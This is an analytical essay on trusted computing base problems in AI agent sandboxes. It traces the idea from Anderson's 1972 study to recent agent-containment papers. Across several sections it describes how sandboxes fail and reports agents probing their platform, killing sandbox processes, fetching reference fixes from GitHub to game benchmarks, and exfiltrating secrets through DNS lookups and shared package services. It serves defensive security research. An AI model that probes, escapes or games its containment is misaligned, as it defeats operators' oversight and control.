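# Trusting the Sandbox: Trusted Computing Base Problems in the Containment of AI Agents

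## What it means to trust the enforcement layer

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by reading files, running shell commands, calling web services, and writing and executing code. Nobody can fully predict the model's next action, and text in a web page or a stranger's file can steer it. Operators therefore usually run the agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to most of the machine and most of the network. These restrictions hold only as long as the software and hardware that enforce them work correctly and nobody has subverted them. Security engineers call this software and hardware the trusted computing base (TCB), an idea that goes back to the shared military computers of the 1970s.

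AI agents have brought the trusted computing base back into discussion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and three US universities, among others, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a process, and enforce security outside it. Security then depends entirely on the enforcement stack, meaning all the layers that hold an agent to its policy, from permission checks and network proxies down to the operating system, the firmware and the processor.

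### Threat models

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, some of them writing their own programs on it, and asked a panel of specialists what that would take. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's answer that a designer first decides which threats the system must withstand, and only then describes an ideal system that would withstand them. The study's second volume gives an example under four headings: use (general programming on data of several classification levels), environment (open), threat (a malicious user), and authorizations (unclassified to top secret). Different entries under these headings would yield a different definition of a secure system.

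A threat model states what the attacker can do, what the designer trusts, and which attacks are out of scope. The same machine can be adequate under one threat model and inadequate under another. Commercial machines of 1972 gave limited protection against accidental violations, because one user's buggy program must not bring down everyone else's. But Anderson judged that virtually none of them gave any protection against a user who deliberately set out to break in.

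*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes an adversary who controls some of the web pages, documents, repository files, and tool output that the agent reads. This adversary has no access to the model's internals and has not already broken the TCB. Beyond stopping this adversary, the paper also requires that a forbidden action should fail when the model makes a mistake or pursues an aim of its own.

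### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel built its ideal system around a reference monitor, a component that checks every access against the policy. A subject, such as a running program, asks to do something to an object, such as a file. The monitor looks up that pair in a table of authorized accesses, sees whether the table grants this kind of access (reading, say, but not writing), and lets the request through or refuses it. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

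1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and nobody has grounds to certify it.

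The report applied the test to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register that kept each user's program inside its own memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran in a privileged state that suspended the bounds check, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was treated as the monitor, it was far too large to analyse completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including supporting software. As evidence that it could be tampered with, Anderson cited the break-ins that testers had already carried out.

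A monitor also needs a trustworthy way to determine who sent a request and which rule applies to it, as Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) observed in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*. If an attacker can forge either input, even a flawless monitor will grant requests it should deny.

### The trusted computing base

Few commercial systems could meet the third requirement. The US Department of Defense (1985) turned Anderson's ideas into an evaluation standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book. It wanted the standard to cover those systems too, including ones whose checking mechanism was too large or complex to verify, so it used the more general term "trusted computing base" (TCB). The glossary defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that enforces a security policy.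 In a general-purpose machine, this may include the entire operating system. The standard warns that the more code the TCB contains, the harder it is to be confident in its enforcement.

Lampson and colleagues defined the TCB more hopefully, as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave harmlessly. They then corrected themselves, since a failure outside the TCB can still matter. A good design ensures that such a failure may deny access the system should have granted but never grants access it should have denied. They called this property "fail-secure".

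The texts differ on whether configuration is part of the TCB. The Department of Defense treated the administrator's settings as an input on which correct enforcement depends, alongside the mechanisms. Lampson (2005), in *Security in Distributed Systems*, lists configuration as an element of the TCB, and Heiser (2008), in lecture slides from the University of New South Wales, counts the system administrator among the trusted entities. Including configuration suits agent sandboxes better, because one wrong line in a settings file can undo the protection provided by all the code beneath it. On that reading, the TCB is all the hardware, firmware, software and configuration whose failure could break the security policy. Because this definition depends on the policy, a machine has no single TCB. For a policy that only web traffic may leave the network, Lampson's slides list the firewall that enforces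 it. A policy about who may read a file would need a different list.

In this vocabulary, "trusted" means only that something is relied upon, while "trustworthy" means that there is good evidence the reliance is justified. In a lecture at the University of Washington, Gribble (2001) gave the example of someone typing a password, who trusts the keyboard's maker, the computer's maker, the operating system, the password library and the application that checks the password. Most people trust the keyboard without having any evidence about it.

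Good evidence of security is hard to get. The Air Force study described "tiger teams", groups of specialists hired to break into systems. A successful break-in proves there was a flaw, but Anderson argued that a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown, because the result depends on how good the team was. No known team had failed by 1972. The Department of Defense concluded that systems whose designers had added security late belong in the lower classes. The TCB of such a system spreads over most of it and resists analysis, so testing is the best evidence available, and no test of anything so complex is exhaustive. Other kinds of evidence include machine-checked proof that code meets a specification.

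### The form of the guarantee

Every guarantee about a sandbox has the same logical form: if the TCB is correct and uncompromised, the policy holds. The threat model adds a condition of its own. Let A stand for the claim that the attacker stays within the threat model, C1 to Cn for the claims that each trusted component works correctly and that nobody has subverted it, and P for the claim that the policy holds. Then the guarantee is

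(A and C1 and C2 and … and Cn) → P

Suppose C4 is false because the host's operating system has a flaw that the agent can reach. The implication is still true, but it no longer supports any conclusion about P. The policy may hold by luck because the agent never finds the flaw, or the agent may find it within the hour, and the guarantee doesn't help predict which. After a component has failed, an operator can no longer cite the guarantee as evidence that the policy holds.

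If the policy was violated even though the design argument was sound, at least one of the formula's conditions was false, and investigators can look for it. The formula also implies that the chance of a violation is at most the chance that A fails plus the chances that each of C1 to Cn fails, whether or not the failures are independent. Each new trusted component adds a term to this sum.

The conditions cover more than bugs. Under the heading "Potentially Invalid Assumptions", Heiser lists five assumptions behind any enforced policy: the policy is unambiguous and consistent, the mechanisms are correctly designed, together they implement the whole policy, they are correctly implemented, and they are correctly installed and administered. Programming mistakes get most of the attention but threaten only the fourth. Even when all five hold, P concerns the policy as written. *Agent Security is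 a Systems Problem* notes that enforcement cannot show that a policy captures what the user meant, and leaves that as an open research problem.

### An agent sandbox from top to bottom

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the model produces text, some of which requests actions. A sound design assumes nothing about that text, so the model is outside the TCB.

Below the model, the agent program reads the model's output, starts the commands it contains and feeds back the results. Whether the program must be trusted depends on where it runs. If it runs inside the sandbox, a hostile model gains little by taking it over. Many agent programs run outside the sandbox, on the developer's account, and start the sandbox themselves. These programs must then be trusted, along with any code they use to interpret the model's output.

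Permission checks come next. These rules determine which commands an agent may run without approval, and the agent must often ask a human to approve the rest. Both the rules and the human approval can fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the rules let one network command run without human approval. The command triggered name lookups that carried secrets off the developer's machine. A human may also approve a request without understanding it. Some products let a second language model decide. The paper objects that this model has no precise specification, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy consistently, and that attackers can target it with adversarial text too.

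Then comes the part most people mean by "sandbox". To see how the varieties differ one has to start from the kernel, the privileged core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Ordinary programs request its services through system calls. Three designs are common:

- A container is a sandbox made of kernel features. The kernel gives the workload its own view of the files, processes and network, caps its use of resources, and can filter its system calls. The workload shares the host's kernel, so every call that passes the filter runs code in the kernel that also protects everything else on the machine.
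- A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that stands between the workload and the host. It answers the workload's system calls itself, so that few reach the host kernel. An attacker normally has to defeat this program first and then get through the narrower opening behind it.
- A microVM is a virtual machine with its own kernel and a minimal set of virtual devices, such as those that Amazon's Firecracker runs. A workload that takes over this inner kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get further it must find a flaw in the virtual devices, in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart with the processor's help) or in the processor.

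The choice goes back at least to Anderson, who described a "shared operating system" approach, in which all users share one secure system, and a "shared machine" approach, in which each user gets a virtual machine and runs an operating system of their choice. The second volume noted that virtual machines might allow too little sharing of data and programs for some applications. Designers of agent sandboxes face the same problem, because the developer and the agent have to work on the same files.

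These designs shrink the attack surface, meaning the interfaces of the TCB that untrusted code can reach, but none of them removes the host kernel from the TCB. With a microVM on Linux, part of the hypervisor is host kernel code, and an ordinary host process emulates the virtual devices. If the host is a rented cloud machine, the cloud provider's hypervisor also runs underneath it.

Some trusted parts run alongside the sandbox. A network proxy forwards only the outgoing requests that the policy allows. A credential store holds passwords and access keys, and either lends the agent a limited key or attaches the key to requests after they leave the sandbox. Although logging blocks nothing, people need it to tell afterwards whether the other parts worked. For this reason, the Department of Defense required systems to protect audit records from alteration, and the logger belongs in the TCB when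 a policy demands accountability.

Firmware and the processor form the bottom layer. Firmware starts the machine and hands control to the kernel, so whoever controls the firmware can change the kernel before it runs. The processor enforces the memory boundaries that every layer above relies on. Through remote attestation, hardware can produce a signed report of which software it loaded, but that report must also be trusted. The classic texts mostly do not analyse this layer. Lampson and colleagues assumed that the hardware and local operating system on each machine were trusted and analysed the rest. Anderson assumed that the hardware worked properly and thought that hardware faults had had little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents.

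### Two rules and what they depend on

Suppose this coding agent works in a microVM on a Linux host, and its policy has two rules. The agent may write only to its project folder, and it may install software packages only through an internal proxy. The table lists what must go right for each rule to hold.

| Component | Write only to the project folder | Install packages only through the proxy |
|---|---|---|
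| Policy settings | Name the right folder and no other as writable | Name the proxy as the only destination |
| Agent program | Sends every command into the sandbox | Starts the sandbox with the restricted network |
| Permission check and the person approving | Let no command run outside the sandbox by mistake | The same |
| MicroVM software and its virtual devices | Share that folder and nothing else | Connect only to the restricted network |
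| Hypervisor | Keeps the virtual machine out of the host's memory | The same |
| Host kernel | Resolves file paths and applies permissions correctly | Applies routing and firewall rules correctly |
| Name lookup service | No role | Carries no data to outside servers |
| Package proxy | No role | Fetches only what the policy allows |
| Credential store | Withholds any key to the host's management interface | Gives the agent no key that opens another route |
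| Developer's own tools, outside the sandbox | Do not run files the agent wrote with the developer's rights | Do not fetch packages at the request of such files |
| Compilers and software updates | Deliver unaltered versions of the programs above | The same |
| Firmware | Starts the intended kernel, unaltered | The same |
| Processor | Enforces memory boundaries | The same |

The first rule depends on eleven components and the second on all thirteen, but people who say "the sandbox" usually mean only the microVM software, perhaps with the hypervisor. If each component had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, an invented figure, the yearly risk would be at most 11 percent for the first rule and 13 percent for the second, not counting attacks outside the threat model. Nobody has real figures of this kind, and the true risk may be far lower because not every failure helps an attacker.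 The calculation still shows why a vendor's confidence in the microVM alone is little reason to trust that either rule will be enforced.

Operators most easily forget the developer's own tools. The agent may legitimately write a build script into the project folder. If the developer later runs that script outside the sandbox, it runs with the developer's rights and can write anywhere those rights allow, even though the microVM has worked correctly throughout. Compilers are also easy to overlook, though Anderson was already asking for compilers that were certified free of trap doors or whose output could be checked independently.

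The second rule shows how a system can be insecure even when each part works as designed. A firewall may block every direct connection, as specified, while a proxy that was never meant to enforce security fetches whatever anyone requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies this flaw in the July 2026 OpenAI incident, where a shared package service made unauthorized outside requests on the agents' behalf.

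A designer can sometimes remove a component from the TCB for a particular purpose. Lampson and colleagues point out that a digitally signed message can come from an untrusted place without loss of confidence, since the recipient checks the signature. Likewise, if the installer checks a signature on each package, the proxy's storage is no longer in the TCB for verifying that packages are genuine. The proxy must still be trusted to enforce the rule in the table, because checking signatures does not control where the agent's requests may go.

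Adding components is a less reliable remedy. Several rows appear in both columns, and a single flaw in the host kernel could defeat both rules. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly separate protections. Schneider argues in *Schneider on Security* that running several copies of a server helps against random faults, but that an attack that compromises one copy would probably compromise the others if repeated. Two nested sandboxes have much the same weakness if both rely on the same kernel flaw staying hidden.

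### Where an agent starts

An intruder attacking a server usually needs one flaw to run code on it and, if the server is sandboxed, another to escape. An attacker who gains control of a coding agent's behaviour does not need the first flaw, because the agent is already allowed to run code. The attacker therefore starts at the interfaces of the TCB: system calls, virtual devices, the proxy's protocol and the shared folder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that these interfaces must withstand adversarial use, as a kernel must safely handle any system call from a hostile process.

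The 1972 study had already ranked users by this measure. Anderson wrote that someone who can program a machine in assembly or in most higher-level languages has the greatest possible control over it, and all but a few of the tools needed to break in. Confining people to a query system takes away most of those tools, though they can still probe for flaws with nonsensical commands and unexpected interruptions. An agent that could only query a database would be similarly limited. A coding agent has a programmer's control over the machine, and restricting it to queries would defeat its purpose.

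Cloud providers also face hostile code at the interface, because their customers can run whatever they like on rented machines. But cloud customers bring their own data, while an agent receives the operator's repository and often the operator's keys. An agent may also start a task harmlessly and become harmful only after reading a poisoned file. Its permissions are harder to specify than those of a phone app, which does roughly the same thing every day, so its developer can list what it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's needs depend on a request in ordinary language and can change halfway through the work, so the policy itself, the first row of the table, may be wrong.

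The Air Force dealt with untrusted insiders by giving every user of a machine the same clearance, which, as Anderson remarked, eliminated the internal threat "by definition". An operator who relies on the model's training to keep it from attacking its sandbox does something similar. Good behaviour does reduce the number of attacks the defences must stop. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges this but insists that security must not depend on good behaviour alone.

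The remaining objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find the flaws in whatever confines it. The paper replies that the failures so far show incomplete implementations and do not prove containment hopeless. It adds that when an operator narrows the set of actions an explicit policy permits, every earlier prohibition stays in force. This holds only if enforcement stays "unchanged" and "correct", but the objection is that enforcement will have flaws. A narrower policy can still help if it closes off an interface the agent would have attacked, but this reduces the attack surface without making the code behind the remaining interfaces more trustworthy. The paper concedes that building and checking such enforcement is difficult, particularly where containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

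## What published agent sandbox designs assume

Most agent sandbox designs published in 2025 and 2026 assume that the agent may be hostile. *SideKernel* (2026), a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS, treats the agent as an attacker with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever the cause of its hostility. *Tracekit Box* (2026), another microVM design, assumes that the attacker controls everything inside the virtual machine, including the design's own helper program, but not the host, the program that signs the records, or the person who approves connections. *Kairos* (2026) uses a monitor to check whatever leaves the agent's isolation boundary, and assumes that the host and the monitor are "trusted and correct entities".

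Designs that run on an ordinary operating system usually trust its kernel too. *AgentKernel* (2026) sends an agent's model calls, tool use and stored memory through adapters, and puts any compromise of the host kernel out of scope. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) studies how a hijacked agent can corrupt its own saved state. It trusts the kernel and the programs that handle monitoring, backups and policy enforcement. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that gives agents narrowly limited permissions, gives an unusually full list of what it trusts, from the Python interpreter to the human who approves requests. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) aims to protect coding benchmarks from the agents they test, and trusts containers and virtual machines to enforce their configured boundaries.

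Four longer accounts explain in more detail why they trust what they do. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) describes PunkGo, a program that checks the actions an agent submits and records them in a log that reveals tampering. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Tencent, propose an operating system in which agents declare what they want to do instead of making system calls. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a control layer for agents on top of Linux or Windows. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report how the company General Reasoning trained agents in 147 task environments, and include the threat model for the sandboxes it used.

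| Design | Trusted | Outside the guarantee | Support for the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Host operating system, isolation mechanisms, policy, reference monitor | An attacker who has already broken the TCB | A stated condition; the paper recommends small, purpose-built components |
| PunkGo, Zhang | PunkGo's log, permission checker and budget ledger; hardware; hash function | Anyone with root access to the host | Memory-safe language, informal proof sketches, tests of five properties |
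| AgenticOS, Zhao and colleagues | Minimal kernel, hardware isolation, cryptography, policy inputs | No list of exclusions; some covert channels remain | The kernel is to be small enough to verify or audit |
| AOS, Sharma and Shah | Policy engine, permission checks, mediation layer, sandbox controls, audit and state management | The accuracy of classifiers that a policy consults | Deterministic, logged decisions; verification is an open problem |
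| Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues | gVisor, environment server, network proxy and other outside services | No list of exclusions | Audits of training runs every one to three days |
| *Kairos* | Isolation layer, monitor, host | Collusion by the model's provider | Assumed in the threat model |
| *Tracekit Box* | Host, background service, network proxy, image builder, signer | An attacker who controls the host, signer or approver | Assumed in the threat model |
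| *AgentKernel* | Agent registry, agent kernel, adapters, one kernel subsystem, cryptography | Host kernel compromise, side channels, physical attacks | Assumed in the threat model |
| *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* | Kernel, defence programs and their storage | An attacker who controls both the agent and the defences | Defences run under a separate account |
| *Agent libOS* | Runtime, Python interpreter, storage, host operating system, human approver and others | Effects that bypass the actions it mediates | Assumed; the paper disclaims being a verified sandbox |
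| *Who Grades the Agent?* | Containers, virtual machines, benchmark authors, evaluation framework | Flaws in containers and virtual machines | An expectation that others will patch the flaws |

### What the lists leave out

Several of these lists are too short if the TCB means everything whose failure could break the policy. PunkGo runs as an ordinary program, and Zhang tested it on Windows 11 but does not list Windows as a trusted component. Whoever controls Windows can stop PunkGo and rewrite its database, so Zhang has to exclude attackers with root access. *AgentKernel* lists only one part of the Linux kernel, the eBPF subsystem, which runs small checked programs inside the kernel. Linux does not isolate that subsystem from the rest of the kernel, so a flaw in an unrelated driver could defeat it. Sharma and Shah leave the operating system off their list, although their control layer depends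 on its isolation features.

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a design for vetting agents' changes to production infrastructure. It places the component that scores consequences, the validators and the console for human approval outside the TCB, though it calls them "security-relevant". The design checks the validators' signatures, but a signature shows only which validator gave a verdict, not whether the verdict is right. The paper acknowledges that evidence has the same problem, since a compromised but authorized source can sign something false. Any of these parts belongs in the TCB if its failure could get a forbidden change approved.

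The Avalon-M1 threat model has a subtler gap. Zarov and colleagues trust nothing inside the sandbox, where agents have a root shell. A server outside the sandbox checks for tampering by fetching a list of files with the time each last changed. But these checks rely on tools inside the sandbox, and an agent that replaced several of those tools together could hide its changes. The team has never seen an agent do this, and it records every tool call in a log outside the sandbox, so a search of the log could reveal an agent that did.

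### The case for assuming a trusted base

A good argument for making the assumption anyway is that any check has to run somewhere, so every design ends up trusting something. Zarov and colleagues considered hashing the checking tools inside the sandbox but rejected the idea as circular, because tools in the same sandbox would compute the hash. Uploading a clean checker would not help either, since an agent with root access controls the shell that runs it.

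Once a designer has said what is trusted, they can argue for the implication in the formula (A and C1 and … and Cn) → P, and other people can establish that each component works. One thorough check of a hypervisor would benefit every design that relies on that hypervisor. Zhang defends PunkGo's assumption on similar grounds, pointing out that seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof, also depends on assumptions about the layers beneath it.

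The assumption also shifts the security problem from the model to software that engineers are better equipped to check. Nobody can specify exactly what a language model will do, but engineers can write a specification for a proxy or a hypervisor and test the code against it or try to prove that it conforms. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the security argument should hold across models. An operator who switches to a more capable model would not have to redo the argument, although that model may be better at finding flaws in the TCB.

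AgenticOS shows what this narrowing looks like. Zhao and colleagues reduce the question of whether an agent can escape to four others:

- Does the minimal kernel isolate agents correctly?
- Does the mediator ever approve a request that it should refuse?
- Does the build tool give an agent interfaces that its declaration never mentioned?
- Does the gateway to the outside world expose raw protocols or credentials?

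These are hard questions, but an engineer would know how to begin on each of them, whereas there is no comparable starting point for working out whether a model will ever try to escape.

### Who checks the trusted components

These designs depend on someone eventually checking them, and the papers mostly leave that to others or to future work. Zhang does more checking than most. PunkGo's core contains no "unsafe" code, which lets Rust programmers bypass the language's memory protections, and it passed tests of all five of its intended properties. The test of its permission boundary covered seven cases, such as writing outside the allowed folder. These tests show that PunkGo gives the right answers in ordinary operation, but they are little evidence of whether it could withstand a determined attacker. Zhang calls PunkGo a "verified kernel" in the introduction, but gives only proof sketches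 for its properties and leaves machine-checked proof to future work.

PunkGo records what an agent reports having done and leaves sandboxing to whoever runs the agent, so it would not contain an agent even if it worked perfectly. An agent with no sandbox might be able to edit PunkGo's database without root access if the agent and PunkGo ran under the same user account.

AgenticOS is a concept, so there is no finished kernel to check. Zhao and colleagues assume that its key logic "can be formally verified or intensively audited", and from this they conclude that the design structurally removes escapes through system calls. But that is true only if the kernel's isolation works, and they concede that errors in its memory management could give an attacker a way in. They also say that the mediator, which interprets requests and applies policy, is more complex than the kernel, and that verifying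 the whole path from an agent's declaration to its behaviour remains difficult.

Sharma and Shah identify takeover of the control layer, including its policy engine and audit system, as a threat. Their enforcement principles require the control layer to deny by default, limit permissions and log its decisions, which it can do only if it still works. They list the boundaries of formal verification for enforcement as an open problem.

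*Who Grades the Agent?* makes the assumption most openly. It acknowledges that agents have already escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines, but assumes that programs such as OpenAI's Daybreak, which uses AI agents for defence, will get such bugs patched. Patching removes only flaws that somebody has found and reported, so it doesn't protect an operator whose own agent finds a flaw first. The paper is more rigorous about its evaluation framework. It trusts the framework's parsers and network controls but keeps attacks on them in scope, so a malformed file that breaks a parser still counts as a failure of the design.

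Zarov and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they report what happened when agents worked against their defences for an entire training run. Each audit round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, and over the run the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The audits were mainly about cheating on tasks, so they are not a security review of gVisor, but they did uncover a protection that had never worked.

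In one task, agents had to write a Redis server, a kind of database, in Rust. One submission was a Rust program that just started a Python server. A second, inner sandbox should have prevented this, but it could not start with the restricted privileges available under gVisor. The grading program silently continued without it and ran the submission as root with access to the sandbox's whole filesystem. The outer boundary held, but the two sandboxes were configured in a way that did not work together. A threat model that listed both as trusted would have looked sound. The team discovered the problem because an agent took advantage of it, and now checks how submissions are built before running them.

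### Attacks the designs exclude

A design can usually exclude physical attacks, because an agent confined to software cannot attach a probe to a memory chip. Excluding a compromised host kernel is harder to justify. No sandbox on a host survives an attacker who controls that host's kernel from the start, but a sandbox should stop an agent that tries to gain control of the kernel from inside it. *AgentKernel* excludes "compromise of the host OS kernel itself", which covers both cases. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* excludes an attacker who controls both the agent and the defences, although a successful escape could put an agent in that position.

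*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the narrower exclusion, leaving out attacks that begin with a broken TCB. But it calls the model "a potential attacker of the TCB itself" and neither assumes nor rules out that the model has hidden aims or a planted backdoor. A few designs also distrust the host. *Airlock* (2026) assumes that the agent has taken over its own kernel and that the host may be malicious, and *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) distrusts the provider's hypervisor and operating system. Both still trust special hardware.

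There is evidence that agents try the excluded attacks. In 25 of the environments, Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the platform instead of doing their tasks. The agents tried to kill or trace the program that ran their commands, killed the sandbox's main process, and moved system libraries. Every such probe ended the agent's own session, and the team found no case of an agent obtaining credentials. In one environment, agents probed the platform in 23 of 146 sessions (about 16 percent). That environment was a hacking contest, which invites such behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary coding work. However, the 120-billion-parameter model was well behind the most capable systems of 2026, and stronger agents should be better at turning a probe into an escape.

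Agents also changed their methods when the team closed a route. After the team removed reference solutions from the stored history of some code repositories, one audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the others. A designer who excludes an attack because it seems unlikely is therefore assuming that the agent won't turn to it once easier routes are closed.

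The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is a test case for *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which treats the model as a potential attacker. The paper identifies three breaches of its security principles in the incident: the package service made unauthorized requests, agents in separate sandboxes could communicate by writing to the service's shared storage, and permission to fetch packages became access to the internet at large. Under the paper's rule, a tool belongs in the TCB if enforcement depends on it, so the package service belonged there.

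The paper's reply, that such failures show incomplete implementations, is a fair diagnosis, but it could explain any escape, because one can always say that the condition that failed was incompletely implemented. Incidents therefore cannot refute the principles, but they show how often operators wrongly believe they have met them.

### Language models in the trusted base

The components discussed so far are mostly ordinary software, which can have a specification even when it has bugs. But some agent systems rely on a language model to make security decisions. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, call the result a probabilistic TCB. They contrast it with the no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as instructions. They ask whether anyone could build memory protection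 on a bit that worked only with some probability.

They give three reasons why such a TCB undermines guarantees. A monitor that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99 percent of the time leaves 1 percent for an attacker to exploit. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. Because these models compute with continuous values, an attacker can use search and optimization to find harmless-looking inputs that cause a violation.

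A 1 percent gap matters more for an agent than it might for a person, because an agent can try more often. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99ⁿ for n attempts) would be 63 percent after 100 attempts and more than 99 percent after 500. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator may stop an agent after a few refusals, but an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than these figures.

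A language model's randomness is only part of the problem. Cryptography can also fail, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that cryptographers can bound the chance of failure under stated assumptions. Making the model deterministic would not be enough, because an attacker could still change the input until the model permitted something prohibited, and the model would still lack a specification.

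A model can enter the TCB in several ways:

- **It writes the policy.** *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that existing tools for turning plain-language instructions into formal policies typically rely on a model whose output nobody validates. A deterministic monitor then faithfully enforces whatever the model wrote. AgenticOS has a related problem. Zhao and colleagues assume that declarations of intent come from a trusted source, but elsewhere in their design the agent submits its own.
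- **It labels data.** Sharma and Shah place classifiers outside the TCB but allow policies to depend on them. If a classifier marks a secret file as public, the monitor will release the file, and will do so every time.
- **It approves actions.** Claude Code combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and optional sandboxing by the operating system. In his survey of the field, Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes Agent-Sentry, which passes ambiguous cases to a language model after two other checks. The whole system stopped 94.3 percent of otherwise successful attacks in two benchmarks, so about one in eighteen got through.

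Researchers disagree on whether the TCB also includes the agent's own model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, puts the model's weights and its system prompt in the TCB but also calls the model an untrusted code generator. These descriptions are compatible because a trusted component need not be trustworthy. Christodorescu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the TCB of agent systems is built on language models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the agent's model outside the TCB and argues that the TCB becomes probabilistic when a model predicts the policy or acts as the monitor. This narrower claim is more useful because engineers can choose not to use a model in either role.

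Neither models nor people have a deterministic specification, and *Agent libOS* explicitly includes the human approver in its TCB. People also sometimes approve things carelessly. But an attacker with a copy of a model, or of a similar one, can privately test thousands of messages before sending the one that works, which is much harder to do with a particular human reviewer.

Whether a model is part of the TCB also depends on its role. If a fixed policy already blocks everything that must never happen, and the model can only add refusals, the model is outside the TCB for that policy. Its mistakes may stop legitimate work, but they cannot permit anything the policy forbids. The difficulty arises when a model's approval is enough to allow an action. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest correcting models with external facts that do not depend on the models' judgement. Their example is SkillFence,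 which used people's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a probabilistic TCB.

### How far these papers represent the field

Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the execution security of AI agents, published between 2023 and 2026, into 17 categories. Only five of the papers are about isolation architectures, and only six are about access control. His collection barely overlaps with the designs in the table, so neither sample comes close to covering the field. He also treated *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* as one work under two titles, because his searches returned the same fourteen authors for both. Their agreement about probabilistic TCBs should therefore be counted as roughly one source, not two.

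A similar pattern appears in Rashidi's sample. In one access-control paper, a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6 percent to zero, provided that nobody had compromised the enforcement framework. Every enforcement mechanism he reviewed also relies on a trustworthy author to specify the policy correctly. Another study he covers gives reason to doubt that policies are specified correctly. An automated system looked for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub, and between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

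Rashidi acknowledges that his search was not exhaustive and that eight of his categories contain a single paper each. He classified papers by the mechanism they propose or measure, and did not count how many assume a trusted kernel or give evidence that it can be trusted. Nobody appears to have published such a count. The papers show that researchers often assume a trustworthy enforcement layer without demonstrating one, but not what share of the field does so. They are even weaker evidence about commercial sandboxes, whose makers may test their products thoroughly without publishing the results.

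## Whether a smaller trusted base is a safer one

Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse and test completely. Security engineers have since extended this into a rule of thumb that the whole TCB should be small. One argument for the rule is that programmers make mistakes at some rate, so a shorter program should contain fewer of them. Another is that people can check a short program in ways that would be impractical for a long one, including machine-checked proof.

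### Lines of code and expected defects

The argument about mistakes comes down to a multiplication:

expected defects = thousands of lines of code × defects per thousand lines

Estimates of fault density vary widely. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, cite one study that found an average of 6 faults per 1,000 lines and a best case of 0.5 to 1, and another that found 1 to 3. They applied the most optimistic figure, 0.5, to the 26 million lines of Linux and expected about 13,000 bugs.

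To illustrate, assume one defect per 1,000 lines. A base of 10,000 lines then has about 10 defects, and a base of 5 million lines has about 5,000. Most defects are no use to an attacker, so suppose an agent could exploit one in a hundred. The small base then has 0.1 exploitable defects on average, and the large one has 50. If these defects occur independently, the chance that a base contains at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the average number. That chance is about 10 percent for the small base and nearly 100 percent for the large one.

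Halving the large base would leave 25 exploitable flaws on average, so it would still almost certainly contain at least one. An attacker might need longer to find one, which helps an operator who patches quickly. But the guarantee becomes much more believable only when the base is small enough that the expected number of exploitable flaws is about one or fewer. Mainstream kernels have far more than that, on both these invented figures and the published estimates.

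The published sizes also measure different things. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives the recent figures for seL4, the kernel with a machine-checked proof, and LionsOS, an operating system built on it.

| Code | Lines | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2018 | 26 million | The source tree, with drivers for hardware that any one machine lacks |
| Windows, 2018 | 60 to 65 million | Probably the whole product |
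| seL4, 2018 | 9,000 | The kernel |
| seL4, 2026 | 10,000 to 12,000 | The kernel, with no file system, network stack or device drivers |
| Linux driver for one Ethernet controller | 4,775 | One driver |
| LionsOS driver for the same controller | 569 | One driver |

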